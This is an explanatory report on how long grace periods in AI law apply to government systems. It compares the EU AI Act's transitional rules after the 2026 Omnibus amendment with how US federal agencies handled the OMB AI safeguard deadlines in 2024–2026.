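# Risks of longer regulatory grace periods for AI used by governments

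## What a grace period is and how one can differ for governments

A grace period is the time between the date a rule starts to apply and the date a particular system or operator must meet it. Legislators have long included them in tax law, building codes and product safety rules, and now include them in artificial intelligence (AI) laws because many companies and public offices were already using AI systems when those laws arrived. Some AI laws give government bodies a different timetable from private firms. The difference matters because governments use AI to help decide who receives benefits, whom the police investigate and who may enter a country, and because public bodies often take a long time to replace their software.

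### One law, two scoring models

A welfare office and a bank in the same EU country might each use an AI model that it bought from a software company some years ago. The office's model scores applicants for housing support, and caseworkers rely on the score when they approve or refuse claims. The bank's model scores loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Then the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the general AI law that the European Union passed in 2024, start to apply.

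The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its use can seriously affect health, safety or rights. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists both benefit eligibility and creditworthiness among such uses. *Recital 58*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, explains why: benefit systems can have a large effect on people's livelihoods, and a credit score can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a phone contract.

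If both organisations had bought new models the week after the rules began, they would have nearly the same duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, each must follow the supplier's instructions, give a trained person real authority to oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in the decision. Each must also carry out an impact assessment, a documented review of whom a system may harm and how to prevent it. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the assessment covers how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it will affect, what could go wrong for them, who will supervise the system and where people can complain. Unlike the bank, the office may not use a system that is missing from an EU database. The bank meets the monitoring duty by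 following the governance rules of financial-services law.

But neither model is new, so under the amended Article 111 of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the rules that start on 2 December 2027 won't apply to the bank's model unless somebody significantly changes its design. Without such a change, the bank could lawfully still be scoring loans with it in 2040. The office's model gets the same exemption, but only until 2 August 2030, when the office and its supplier must comply even if the model hasn't changed. In the meantime, both organisations must follow data protection law and the Act's outright bans on certain practices, which don't exempt old systems.

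### The vocabulary

In each case the software company is the provider, which develops an AI system or supplies it under its own name. The office and the bank are deployers, which use the system in their work. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a public authority can be either, so a welfare office whose own staff built its model is both and has both sets of duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer also takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one.

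The application date is the day a legal duty starts to apply in general. The end date is the day a grace period closes for the systems it covers. A legacy system is one that was already on the market or in use before the application date, and grandfathering means exempting legacy systems from a new rule with no end date. Only the bank's old model, not the office's, is grandfathered in this strict sense. The law firm CMS uses the word more broadly, for all the Act's transitional rules, including some with a fixed end date.

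The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that the grace period applies to a type and model of AI system. If one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same unchanged design are also covered. On that reading, a second welfare office could install the product a first office already used in 2029 and still count as running a legacy system.

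A significant change to a legacy system ends its grace period and makes it subject to the full rules. The European Commission's *Recital 177* equates the term with another in the Act, "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition fits legacy systems badly because most of them never went through such an assessment, so there is no original plan to compare the change with. If the office moved its model from housing support to disability benefits, the purpose would clearly have changed. If it retrained the model on last year's claims, lawyers could argue either way about whether the change was significant. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) counts the term among those whose definitions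 raise as many questions as they answer.

An extension gives a specific system a later deadline, and a waiver exempts it from a specific requirement. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the US government's rules for its own agencies let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement when meeting it would raise overall risk or obstruct critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and can revoke it. Agencies must also report their waivers and disclose them to the public, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

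### Four ways to be longer or looser

Somebody who wants governments to have a longer or looser timetable could mean any of four things, and they have quite different effects.

Legislators could set a later application date for public bodies. Until that date, the rules would not apply to new systems or old ones, so offices could keep buying and launching models without complying. The delay would also increase the number of legacy systems. When the EU delayed the start of its rules for uses such as benefit and credit scoring by sixteen months, it did so for both public and private operators, and every system that reaches the market in those months will count as legacy.

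A later end to the grace period gives more time only to legacy systems, while new systems must comply at once. Grandfathering is the extreme case, in which the grace period never ends. The length of a grace period ordinarily means the time between when new systems must comply and when legacy systems must, and most arguments about "more time for government" are about this interval.

Legislators could also make the rules cover fewer systems by defining a legacy system broadly, setting a high bar for what counts as a significant change, or exempting some uses altogether. Mondaq reports that under the American memorandum, a pilot project may be exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency still applies the minimum safeguards where practicable. This exemption has no set length in months, and its effect depends on how many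 systems an agency can describe as pilots.

Finally, the penalties after the end date could be weaker. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a deployer that breaches its duties under the AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, so a bank with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. According to CMS, fines for the EU's own institutions are capped at €750,000, except for banned practices. Regulators can also be lenient without any legal text. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, a recommendation from an advisory body on US administrative procedure, distinguishes waivers, which excuse a party in advance, from an agency's decision not to pursue a past violation. A regulator that quietly makes that decision for other public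 bodies gives them extra time that doesn't appear in the statute.

A state body can be worse off on one of these counts and better off on another. The welfare office, for example, starts on the same day as the bank but is treated more strictly in having an end date, which the bank does not. But if its country has chosen not to fine public authorities, the office faces no fine for missing its deadline, while the bank faces a possible eight-figure fine if it alters its model and fails to comply. The bank has the longer grace period, but that does not show which of them is under more pressure to fix its model.

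### Why legislators grant the time at all

The official reasons for the AI Act's grace period, in the European Commission's text of Recital 177, are legal certainty, time to adapt, and avoiding disruption by letting people keep using the systems they have. In practice there are four separate arguments, and they do not all support the same kind of relief.

Sunk investment is the most familiar argument for a grace period. If a welfare office signed a seven-year contract two years before the law took effect, an immediate duty to replace the system would write off the remaining five years. The argument is good while the contract lasts, but it weakens every year, so it supports an end date much better than it supports grandfathering.

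Missing technical standards are a different problem. A standard turns a broad requirement, such as accuracy or human oversight, into tests that an engineer can run. Under the AI Act, a system that conforms to an official standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement, so a provider without the standard has to guess whether it complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, shows the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. EU legislators cited this delay and the late creation of national supervisors as their reasons for the 2026 postponement. The missing standards are a strong argument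 for a later start, but that argument applies equally to every owner and to systems of every age, and only until the standards exist.

The office and the bank do differ in continuity of service. A borrower can try another lender while the first one repairs its model, but a claimant has no other welfare office to apply to, so payments may stop if the office switches off its system without a replacement. This is a reason to avoid abrupt deadlines for public services, but it does not determine how long a grace period should be, and it does little to justify leaving a faulty model unrepaired.

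The fourth argument is fairness to those who relied on the old rules. The bank bought a lawful product, and a new duty changes the terms of that purchase afterward. The state probably cannot make the same complaint, since it makes the law. But a town's welfare office has about as much influence over an EU regulation as a local savings bank, and perhaps less.

### Three positions on public bodies

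This leaves open whether government bodies should have their own timetable. Supporters of giving them more time argue that public agencies buy slowly, run older software and have trouble hiring specialists, so a deadline that a bank can meet may push an agency into breaking the rules or hurriedly shutting a system down. EU legislators showed some sympathy for this concern in *Recital 58* of the AI Act, which says the Act should not hamper innovation in public administration, but only for systems that pose no high risk. The argument holds only if agencies really do have less capacity than private firms and use the extra years to close the gap.

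Others would give public bodies less time because the state has coercive power. A welfare office can cut off somebody's income and a police force can detain people, and the people affected can't switch to another provider. In Recital 177, the legislators gave "public accountability" as their reason for setting an end date for public authorities' systems but not for private ones. A defender of this view has to show both that errors by the state do more harm than comparable private errors and that an earlier deadline would reduce the state's errors.

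Regulators can also set grace periods by how an AI system is used, regardless of who owns it. A person claiming benefits has the same interest in a correct score whether civil servants run the model or the city pays a company to do it, but under a timetable based on ownership, the deadline could depend on who holds the contract. The Act already bases some duties on use. The European Commission's *Recital 96* extends impact assessments to private firms that provide public services such as education, healthcare or housing, and to certain banks and insurers. However, a national bank and a small town's welfare office may have very different chances of meeting the same deadline. Supporters of equal treatment can reply that size explains this difference better than ownership does, since a tax ministry may be better equipped than a small lender.

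## The timetable for public authorities in the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has a separate timetable for public bodies, stricter than the private one in some respects and looser in others. Most of it is in Article 111. EU legislators rewrote part of that article in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules.

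### How Articles 111 and 113 fit together

The general application date in Article 113 was 2 August 2026, but the amended article delays the core high-risk rules (Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III). They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefit eligibility, credit scoring, hiring, policing and border control. For AI that falls under the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as the software in some medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

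The second paragraph of Article 111 begins by exempting unchanged legacy systems. In the text that the European Union published in July 2026, the next sentence begins with "In any case" and requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" to comply by 2 August 2030. That is the latest possible date for a public body. A welfare office that significantly changes its model's design in 2028 has to comply that year.

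A lawyer would have only a weak argument that a public system launched in 2029 also has until August 2030. Read alone, the "in any case" sentence isn't limited to legacy systems, but the article's heading restricts it to systems "already placed on the market or put into service", and the sentence only makes sense as a limit on the exemption just before it.

The cut-off date for counting as a legacy system also moved. In the original Act it was 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. The amended clause refers to the application date, which now depends on the type of system, so SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives cut-offs of December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. The grace period for public authorities ends on the same date for both groups, so a public hospital with a legacy Annex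 I device gets 24 months after the rules start to apply, and a welfare office with a legacy Annex III system gets 32.

The EU gives governments more time than some operators of AI systems but less than others. A public legacy system gets 32 months that a new system doesn't get, while a private legacy system gets a permanent exemption. Two other groups that do have deadlines got less time than public authorities. Providers whose AI generates images, text or sound had four months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Providers of general-purpose models, the large models that other products build on, got two years. However, marking an image is a much smaller job than documenting and testing a welfare office's benefits model.

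### What the Omnibus changed for each system

The Omnibus shortened the period between the start of the rules and the end date for public bodies with Annex III systems from 48 months to 32. Legislators delayed the start by 16 months and left the end date unchanged, so no public body has to comply earlier than before. The effect depends on when a system first went into use.

| First use of an Annex III system with an unchanged design | Original deadline | Deadline now, public authority | Deadline now, private firm |
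|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2030 if public, none if private | 2 August 2030 | None |
| From 2 August 2026 to 1 December 2027 | At launch | 2 August 2030 | None |
| From 2 December 2027, new design | At launch | At launch | At launch |

Nothing changed for systems in the top row. An office that installed its model in 2025 must still comply by August 2030, as the original Act required. That deadline is six years after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

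People lost protection from the systems in the middle row. A public system that goes live in those sixteen months would originally have had to meet the high-risk rules from its first day. It can now run without meeting them for 32 to 48 months, depending on its launch date. A private system launched in the same months would also have had to comply immediately, and now may never have to. Calling the Omnibus a sixteen-month delay therefore understates its effect on these systems.

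While the Omnibus was still a proposal, the EU's two data protection bodies pointed out in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) that the later cut-off lets more high-risk systems qualify as legacy. The two are the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They also recalled that in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, they had opposed the exemption for systems already on the market.

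### Later copies of an old design

More systems can qualify for the grace period even after December 2027, because it also covers later copies of an unchanged design. Recital 39 of the Omnibus bases eligibility on the date when the first unit of a "type and model" reached the EU market or went into service there.

Suppose a supplier installs version 4 of its benefits software in one town in October 2027, and a second town buys the same version in June 2028, six months after the high-risk rules start. Under the recital's test, the relevant date is October 2027, so the second town's copy is a legacy system. The "in any case" sentence still gives that town a deadline of 2 August 2030, about 26 months after its purchase. A third town that installed version 4 in July 2030 would have a few weeks to comply. A bank that bought an unchanged 2027 credit model in 2035 would have no deadline.

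An authority could probably put a new copy into service in 2028 and wait until 2030 to comply. The rule is in a recital, though, and the EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but doesn't let them override the articles. Article 111 refers to "systems" and doesn't mention types or models. EU product law generally treats each unit as reaching the market separately, so a claimant's lawyer could argue that the second town's copy was new in June 2028. The town would answer that the article is ambiguous and that legislators wrote the recital to settle this point. The town has the better argument, but no court has yet had to decide.

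The recital also requires the first unit to have been on the market "lawfully". If the October 2027 installation broke data protection law, it's unclear whether it could still bring the later ones under the grace period.

A bigger problem is deciding what counts as the same design. The phrase "type and model" suits identical factory-made machines, but benefits software often varies between buyers, since a supplier may train the model on each town's past claims and set different thresholds. Two towns could then buy software with the same name but quite different models. An office that buys an exact copy has a good case for waiting until 2030, but one that has the supplier retrain the model on local data would be taking a legal risk by waiting.

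### Whose systems count as public

The 2030 date covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities", and it's surprisingly hard to say which systems those are.

In the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in documents such as the instructions and sales material. This definition works well enough for software that only a welfare office would buy, but badly for a hiring tool sold to any employer. If a town hall uses such a tool to sort job applications, the supplier can say that it did not design the product specifically for public authorities, and the town hall could then claim the open-ended private exemption. Its job applicants would have less protection than people applying to the same town hall for housing support.

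The opposite reading, in which selling to a few town halls makes the whole product one "intended" for public authorities, also has awkward results. The supplier would have to bring the product into compliance by August 2030. If it also installed the redesigned version on its private customers' machines, those customers would lose their exemption. The supplier may find it cheaper to keep an old version for private buyers or to stop selling to public ones.

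It is also unclear whether the deadline covers contractors. Annex III repeatedly refers to uses "by or on behalf of" public bodies, and its entry on benefits covers systems that authorities use themselves and systems that others use on their behalf. Article 111 uses only the phrase "by public authorities". If that omission is deliberate, a company deciding benefit claims under contract to a city would have no deadline, even though the city would have one if its own staff ran the same model. A city could then escape the deadline by outsourcing. This reading seems hard to reconcile with public accountability, the reason legislators gave for the deadline, so a court would have good grounds to include contractors, though the text doesn't guarantee that outcome.

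It is also unclear which organisations are "public authorities". A ministry clearly is one, a state university or a city-owned hospital might be, and a water company in which the city holds 60% of the shares is more doubtful. Legislators used a different phrase, "bodies governed by public law", for the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, which suggests that the two groups may not be identical.

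The 2030 duty falls on both the provider and the deployer, and the office can't do the provider's part alone. It can train staff and keep logs, but it probably can't reconstruct how the provider chose the training data in 2022. If the provider has gone bankrupt by 2030, there may be nobody who can. Article 111 contains no exception for that case, so the office would presumably have to replace the system.

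### Border and police databases

The Act does give government longer to comply for one group of systems, the AI components of the EU's large shared databases on borders, migration and crime. Annex X lists the laws behind these databases, which include the Schengen Information System, where police and border guards share alerts about people and objects; the Visa Information System; and Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum applicants. Under Article 111(1), components on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply.

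That is almost 41 months after the cut-off, and five months later than the deadline for a welfare office. The paragraph is also looser because it doesn't end the grace period when a system is significantly changed, as happens with the welfare office's model. An agency could apparently rework a database component in 2029 and keep the extra time, unless the rework was so extensive that it created a new system. The only interim requirement is that officials take the Act's standards into account in the periodic evaluations that each database's own law prescribes.

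Legislators didn't update the paragraph's cut-off for database components when they moved the start of the Annex III rules to December 2027, which leaves a four-month gap. A high-risk component added in September 2027 would miss the cut-off but predate the start of the general rules. The wording alone doesn't settle when that component must comply. On one reading, it falls under the ordinary regime for public authorities and must comply by 2 August 2030, before a component added in July 2027 would have to. On another, the ordinary regime excludes database components, so it must comply as soon as the rules start.

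The extra time has a practical justification, since a shared database connects to systems in many countries and a badly timed replacement could disrupt all of them. But the AI in question may help officials judge whether a traveller is a security risk or whether an asylum claim is credible. Most people whose records are in these databases are not EU citizens, so they can't vote against the governments that wrote the exception. The technical difficulty might justify a late deadline for rebuilding a component, but it doesn't justify letting an agency change one significantly in the meantime without meeting the rules.

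### The office and the bank, date by date

In this example, the same welfare office and bank both have models that went live in spring 2025, and neither design changes until the date shown.

| Date | Welfare office | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's bans start to apply | The Act's bans start to apply |
| Spring 2025 | Housing-support model goes live | Credit model goes live |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start; the old model is exempt for now, but any new design must comply | Same |
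| June 2028 | A neighbouring office installs an identical copy and has until 2030 | Another bank installs an identical copy and has no deadline |
| 2 August 2030 | The office and its supplier must comply | Nothing changes |
| March 2031 | Already under the full rules | The supplier redesigns the model and the full rules apply |

If the office had signed a seven-year contract in 2025, the contract would have almost two years left at the deadline. The office would need the supplier to upgrade the product, and whether that costs extra depends on the contract's terms on changes in the law.

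Suppose two people apply for housing support in January 2030, one to this office and one in a town that bought a newly designed model in 2028. The second town already has all of a deployer's duties towards its applicant, while this office has none of them yet. The two applicants could have the same income and the same kind of housing problem, and they would still be owed different duties because of the age of their town's software.

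### The law that applies in the meantime

The first applicant still has some protection, because the Act's outright bans also cover old systems. They forbid, for example, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predicting from a profile alone that somebody will commit a crime. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Police may still use AI to generate child abuse material where national law permits it for criminal proceedings.

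Read literally, Article 111 exempts operators of legacy systems from all of "this Regulation" except the bans, not only from the high-risk chapter. A lawyer could therefore argue that even the Act's mild duty to support staff in learning about AI doesn't cover caseworkers who use a legacy model.

Data protection law gives applicants more protection. Under the amended Article 2, the AI Act doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the separate directive for police forces. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. If the office's caseworkers nearly always follow the model's score, the model may already be making automated decisions in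 the legal sense, and the office would then need a legal basis with safeguards for the applicant.

National administrative law also gives some protection. A refused applicant can usually demand reasons and appeal to a tribunal, which a rejected borrower generally can't do in the same way. But appeals correct decisions one at a time, after the harm, and only for people who file them. They don't require the authority to test whether its model makes more mistakes about one group than another. The applicant may not even know that a model was used.

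Under the amended Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents that operators keep under the AI Act. An office with a legacy model hasn't had to create those documents, so there may be nothing to obtain. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws.

The Omnibus added Article 4a, which permits providers and deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The legislators wanted this permission in place early so that providers could prepare. A welfare office could therefore check its model for ethnic bias well before 2030, subject to conditions on security and deletion, but the article does not require it to.

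The GDPR may also change. The Omnibus on AI was one half of a larger package, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the other half, which covers data and privacy among other subjects, is still going through the legislative process. Its outcome could affect the argument that the long wait for the AI Act is acceptable because the GDPR fills the gap.

### Why legislators postponed the rules, and who objected

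The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk rules were due to start. Besides the late standards and national supervisors, the legislators wrote in recital 40 that official guidance was late and that starting on time would have raised compliance costs too much. These are all reasons for moving the start date. In recitals 39 and 40, which deal with the timing, the legislators gave no reason for leaving the end date for public authorities in 2030.

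Under the Commission's original plan, as the EDPB and the EDPS described it, the rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the supporting material was available, and no later than the dates now in the Act. The two bodies accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", but doubted that a moveable deadline gave enough legal certainty. They asked legislators to consider keeping the Act's original timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

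Legislators fixed the dates, but chose the latest ones in the Commission's plan. They didn't adopt the suggestion about transparency, and postponed almost all of Sections 1 to 3 together. This seems a mistake, at least for public bodies. Late standards are a good reason to postpone accuracy testing, but an office doesn't need a European technical standard to tell applicants on a form that it uses a scoring model.

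The process also undercut one of its own aims. In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland warned that companies and the public sector needed notice of the requirements well before August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Until then, offices that took the law seriously had to prepare for a deadline that politicians were working to postpone, and the delay meant that offices that had done nothing did not miss it.

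Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament from Germany, told Tech Policy Press that the legacy exemption is "a loophole" and "a weak spot". Shadow AI Watch quotes more of the remarks, in which Lagodinsky worries that companies now have a reason to launch products before the rules start, especially the riskiest products, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave Tech Policy Press the example of a hiring system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 and may then stay outside the Act indefinitely.

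The type-and-model rule makes this objection stronger, since a single small installation in November 2027 could shelter every later sale of the same design. On the other side, a company has to freeze its design to keep the exemption, and in a field that moves as quickly as AI, a frozen product may soon be hard to sell. That reply is convincing for chatbots. It's much less convincing for the simple statistical models that banks and welfare offices use for scoring, which can stay in service for years with little change. For public buyers the incentive is weaker, as rushing a system out gains them at most until August 2030. (Tech Policy Press gives 31 December 2030 for public authorities, but that is the date for the border and police databases.)

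European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, objected to reopening the law at all. According to its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the file "should not have existed in this form", because legislators were amending high-risk rules that hadn't yet applied to anyone. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement against the final agreement, argues that powerful companies will learn to treat the time before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. DLA Piper takes the calmer view that the Act is not suspended and that its bans, high-risk categories and sanctions all remain. Both can be right, since the law kept its structure but its timetable changed.

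In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, Raposo (2026) makes a different complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. Raposo argues that the standards will be too general to help, because the same ones must serve healthcare, policing and education. If that is correct, an office could wait for the standards and still not learn from them how to test a benefits model.

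The Commission must report on how the Act is working by 2 August 2029, one year before the deadline for public authorities, and propose amendments where appropriate. Agencies that are behind by then will have an obvious opportunity to ask for more time, and legislators will have a precedent for granting it.

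## What happened when governments set AI deadlines for their own agencies

Public authorities in the EU have until 2030 to bring their old AI systems into compliance, so nobody yet knows how they will use the time. In 2024 and again in 2025, the White House ordered American federal agencies to put safeguards on their riskiest AI systems by a set date or stop using them. Both deadlines have passed, and agencies must publish lists of the AI they use, so outsiders can check part of what happened.

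### The first American deadline

On 28 March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued a memo on how agencies should manage their use of AI, known by its number, M-24-10. OMB gave agencies until 1 December, a little over eight months, to assess the likely harms of every AI system that significantly affected people's rights or safety, test it in real conditions and meet several other requirements. Agencies had to stop using any system that missed the deadline until it complied.

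Besides waivers, an agency had two ways to avoid the deadline. Its chief AI officer could determine, after a documented risk assessment, that a system didn't belong in the category. Or the agency could ask OMB for an extension, on terms that looked strict. Each extension covered one specific use of AI, lasted at most a year and could not be renewed. Agencies had to apply by 15 October, explain why they couldn't comply and how they would limit the risks in the meantime, and present a plan for complying.

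By 16 December 2024, US federal agencies had listed 227 uses of AI that affected rights or safety, and 206 of them had deadline extensions, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a page on the website of the federal Chief Information Officers Council.

Although 206 of the 227 systems had extensions, other figures from the same day suggest that agencies had met many of the requirements. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), written by the government's chief information officer, reported that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of the systems and independent evaluations for more than 70%. If so, at most 45 of the 227 lacked an impact assessment, and at least 161 of the 206 with extensions already had one. A single unmet requirement made an extension necessary. Agencies also had to apply six weeks before the deadline, when a careful official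 would rather ask for time than risk having to turn off a tool that doctors were using.

So most of the systems given extensions were probably partly finished. But the agencies reported these figures themselves, and some of the assessments may predate the memo, in which case the deadline didn't prompt them. Appeals were further behind, with only about half of the systems affecting rights letting people contest the result or opt out in favour of a human.

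Burgan (2024), in *Feds double AI use cases in 2024 to 1700*, counted 145 of the 227 systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital network, and 34 at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Even if every system elsewhere had an extension, at least 124 of the 145 at Veterans Affairs must have had one too. The 91% extension rate therefore mainly reflects one health system and does not show how a typical federal agency behaves.

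OMB judged each request partly by whether refusing it would interrupt a critical government service. This is the continuity argument for grace periods applied case by case, and it is hard to reject when the system helps read medical scans. The public figures don't show how many requests OMB refused.

The number of covered systems also kept growing as more agencies reported. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 351, out of more than 2,100 AI uses in total. The 206 extensions counted in December would be 59% of those 351 systems.

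A new administration replaced the memo before the longest extensions would have ended on 1 December 2025, so it is unknown whether OMB would have kept its promise not to renew extensions.

### A new clock in April 2025

President Trump revoked the executive order behind M-24-10 soon after taking office and told OMB to revise the memo. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two texts and found more continuity than they had expected. The new memo kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public lists and the order to stop using systems that fall short. It merged AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety into one category, high-impact AI, and gave less weight to bias and equity. Friedler helped write AI policy in the Biden White House and so has a stake in its legacy, but anyone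 can check the comparison against the memos.

Agencies now had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the safeguards. After that, OMB said, an agency with a non-compliant system "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The new deadline was sixteen months after the first one and four months after the end of a full extension.

M-25-21 also changed how agencies could avoid missing a deadline. Its rules on waivers and pilots contain no procedure for requesting an extension, so a late agency could no longer simply ask for more time. Reclassifying a system, however, became easier. In 2024 the chief AI officer had to make that decision personally, based on a risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days. Under the new memo, another official can make it by sending the chief AI officer written documentation, and OMB receives the decision if it asks. Agencies must still publish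 a summary with a justification. Small, short pilots became exempt. An agency that expected to miss the deadline therefore had good reason to reconsider whether its system was high-impact or past the pilot stage.

The second deadline also blurred the line between old and new systems. Under M-25-21, an agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system, so new systems should have had no grace period. But agencies had a year to document all of the safeguards, and some seem to have treated that deadline as covering everything.

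The clearest example is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by photographing their faces. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people, began using it in May 2025, about seven weeks after the memo. *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), an article by the federal technology news site FedScoop, reported that in January 2026 ICE still hadn't finished the impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or created a way to appeal. FedScoop also found that ICE had begun using an AI tool to score job applicants' résumés that month, while the tool's pre-deployment testing was still under way. Neither tool was in use when the memo came out. The deadline was meant to give agencies time to repair old systems, but ICE used that time to launch new ones without the safeguards, and a later application date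 would allow much the same.

### What agencies did by April 2026

After the second deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes fifteen of them by name.

| Agency | Position after 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 systems in use; retired four or moved them back to development |
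| Labor | Paused or ended systems that fell short; listed one high-impact system |
| NASA | Removed systems that fell short; its one high-impact system still lacked an independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot; listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact systems |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system; another, already in use, still fell short |
| Energy | Reclassified two systems in use |
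| General Services Administration | Ended nothing; its list showed no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Reported no high-impact systems |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Published no update |

The Department of Veterans Affairs is the best evidence for longer grace periods. Most of the systems that needed extra time in 2024 were its own, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and by April 2026 it reported safeguards for every high-impact system it was using. If OMB had strictly enforced the December 2024 deadline, the department might have had to switch off useful medical software because an evaluation was missing. But the department reported these safeguards itself, and its entries don't show how good the assessments were.

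The five departments that published nothing included the ones that run federal policing, the borders and the largest health programmes. They may have had safeguards that they hadn't yet published. FedScoop also notes that DHS had been operating at limited capacity for more than 50 days during a partial government shutdown, after a 43-day shutdown the year before. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, didn't accept the shutdowns as an excuse, because the date was known a year ahead. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology policy, said agencies had been working on much the same safeguards since March 2024, and called two years "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies".

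The deadline led agencies to withdraw some systems. Labor, NASA and Veterans Affairs took AI out of use or returned it to an earlier stage, and Labor and NASA cited the federal rules as the reason. The agencies made these decisions themselves and probably gave up the tools that mattered least to them. But they would have had no reason to give up any if missing the deadline had carried no consequence.

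Agencies also avoided the rules by reclassifying systems, since a system that isn't labeled high-impact can't be overdue. Some of this looks like honest correction. The Department of Energy's two reclassified systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that is unlikely to be the principal basis for decisions about anybody's rights. Other cases are harder to judge from outside. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact AI, but in September its inspector general concluded that it needed better classifications for such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

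What counts as high-impact AI can also change for the whole government. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. The EU, by contrast, puts recruitment tools on its high-risk list. An American agency can now conclude from the memo that a similar tool never had a deadline.

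Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Department of Energy didn't count as high-impact. The rarity of waivers is less reassuring than it may seem, because few agencies would choose one if they could reclassify the system instead. A waiver lifts one requirement and must be recertified every year, while reclassification removes all the requirements with no annual renewal.

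*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register of the government's published lists, counts 3,611 AI systems across 41 agencies, 445 of them high-impact. Roughly seven in ten agencies have reported nothing on each of the main safeguards, and only 16 systems have a recorded appeal process. Agencies may have safeguards they did not report, and the register has no date to show whether it includes the updates agencies posted after April. It is useful mainly as a warning that the better-documented departments may not be typical.

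### Homeland Security's list

DHS's AI affects people who can be detained or deported. In January 2026 the department listed 51 active systems as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It labeled another 46 "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". These are uses, such as law enforcement or biometrics, that OMB's memo treats as high-impact unless an official rules otherwise. Officials had therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 systems that were either listed as high-impact or presumed to be.

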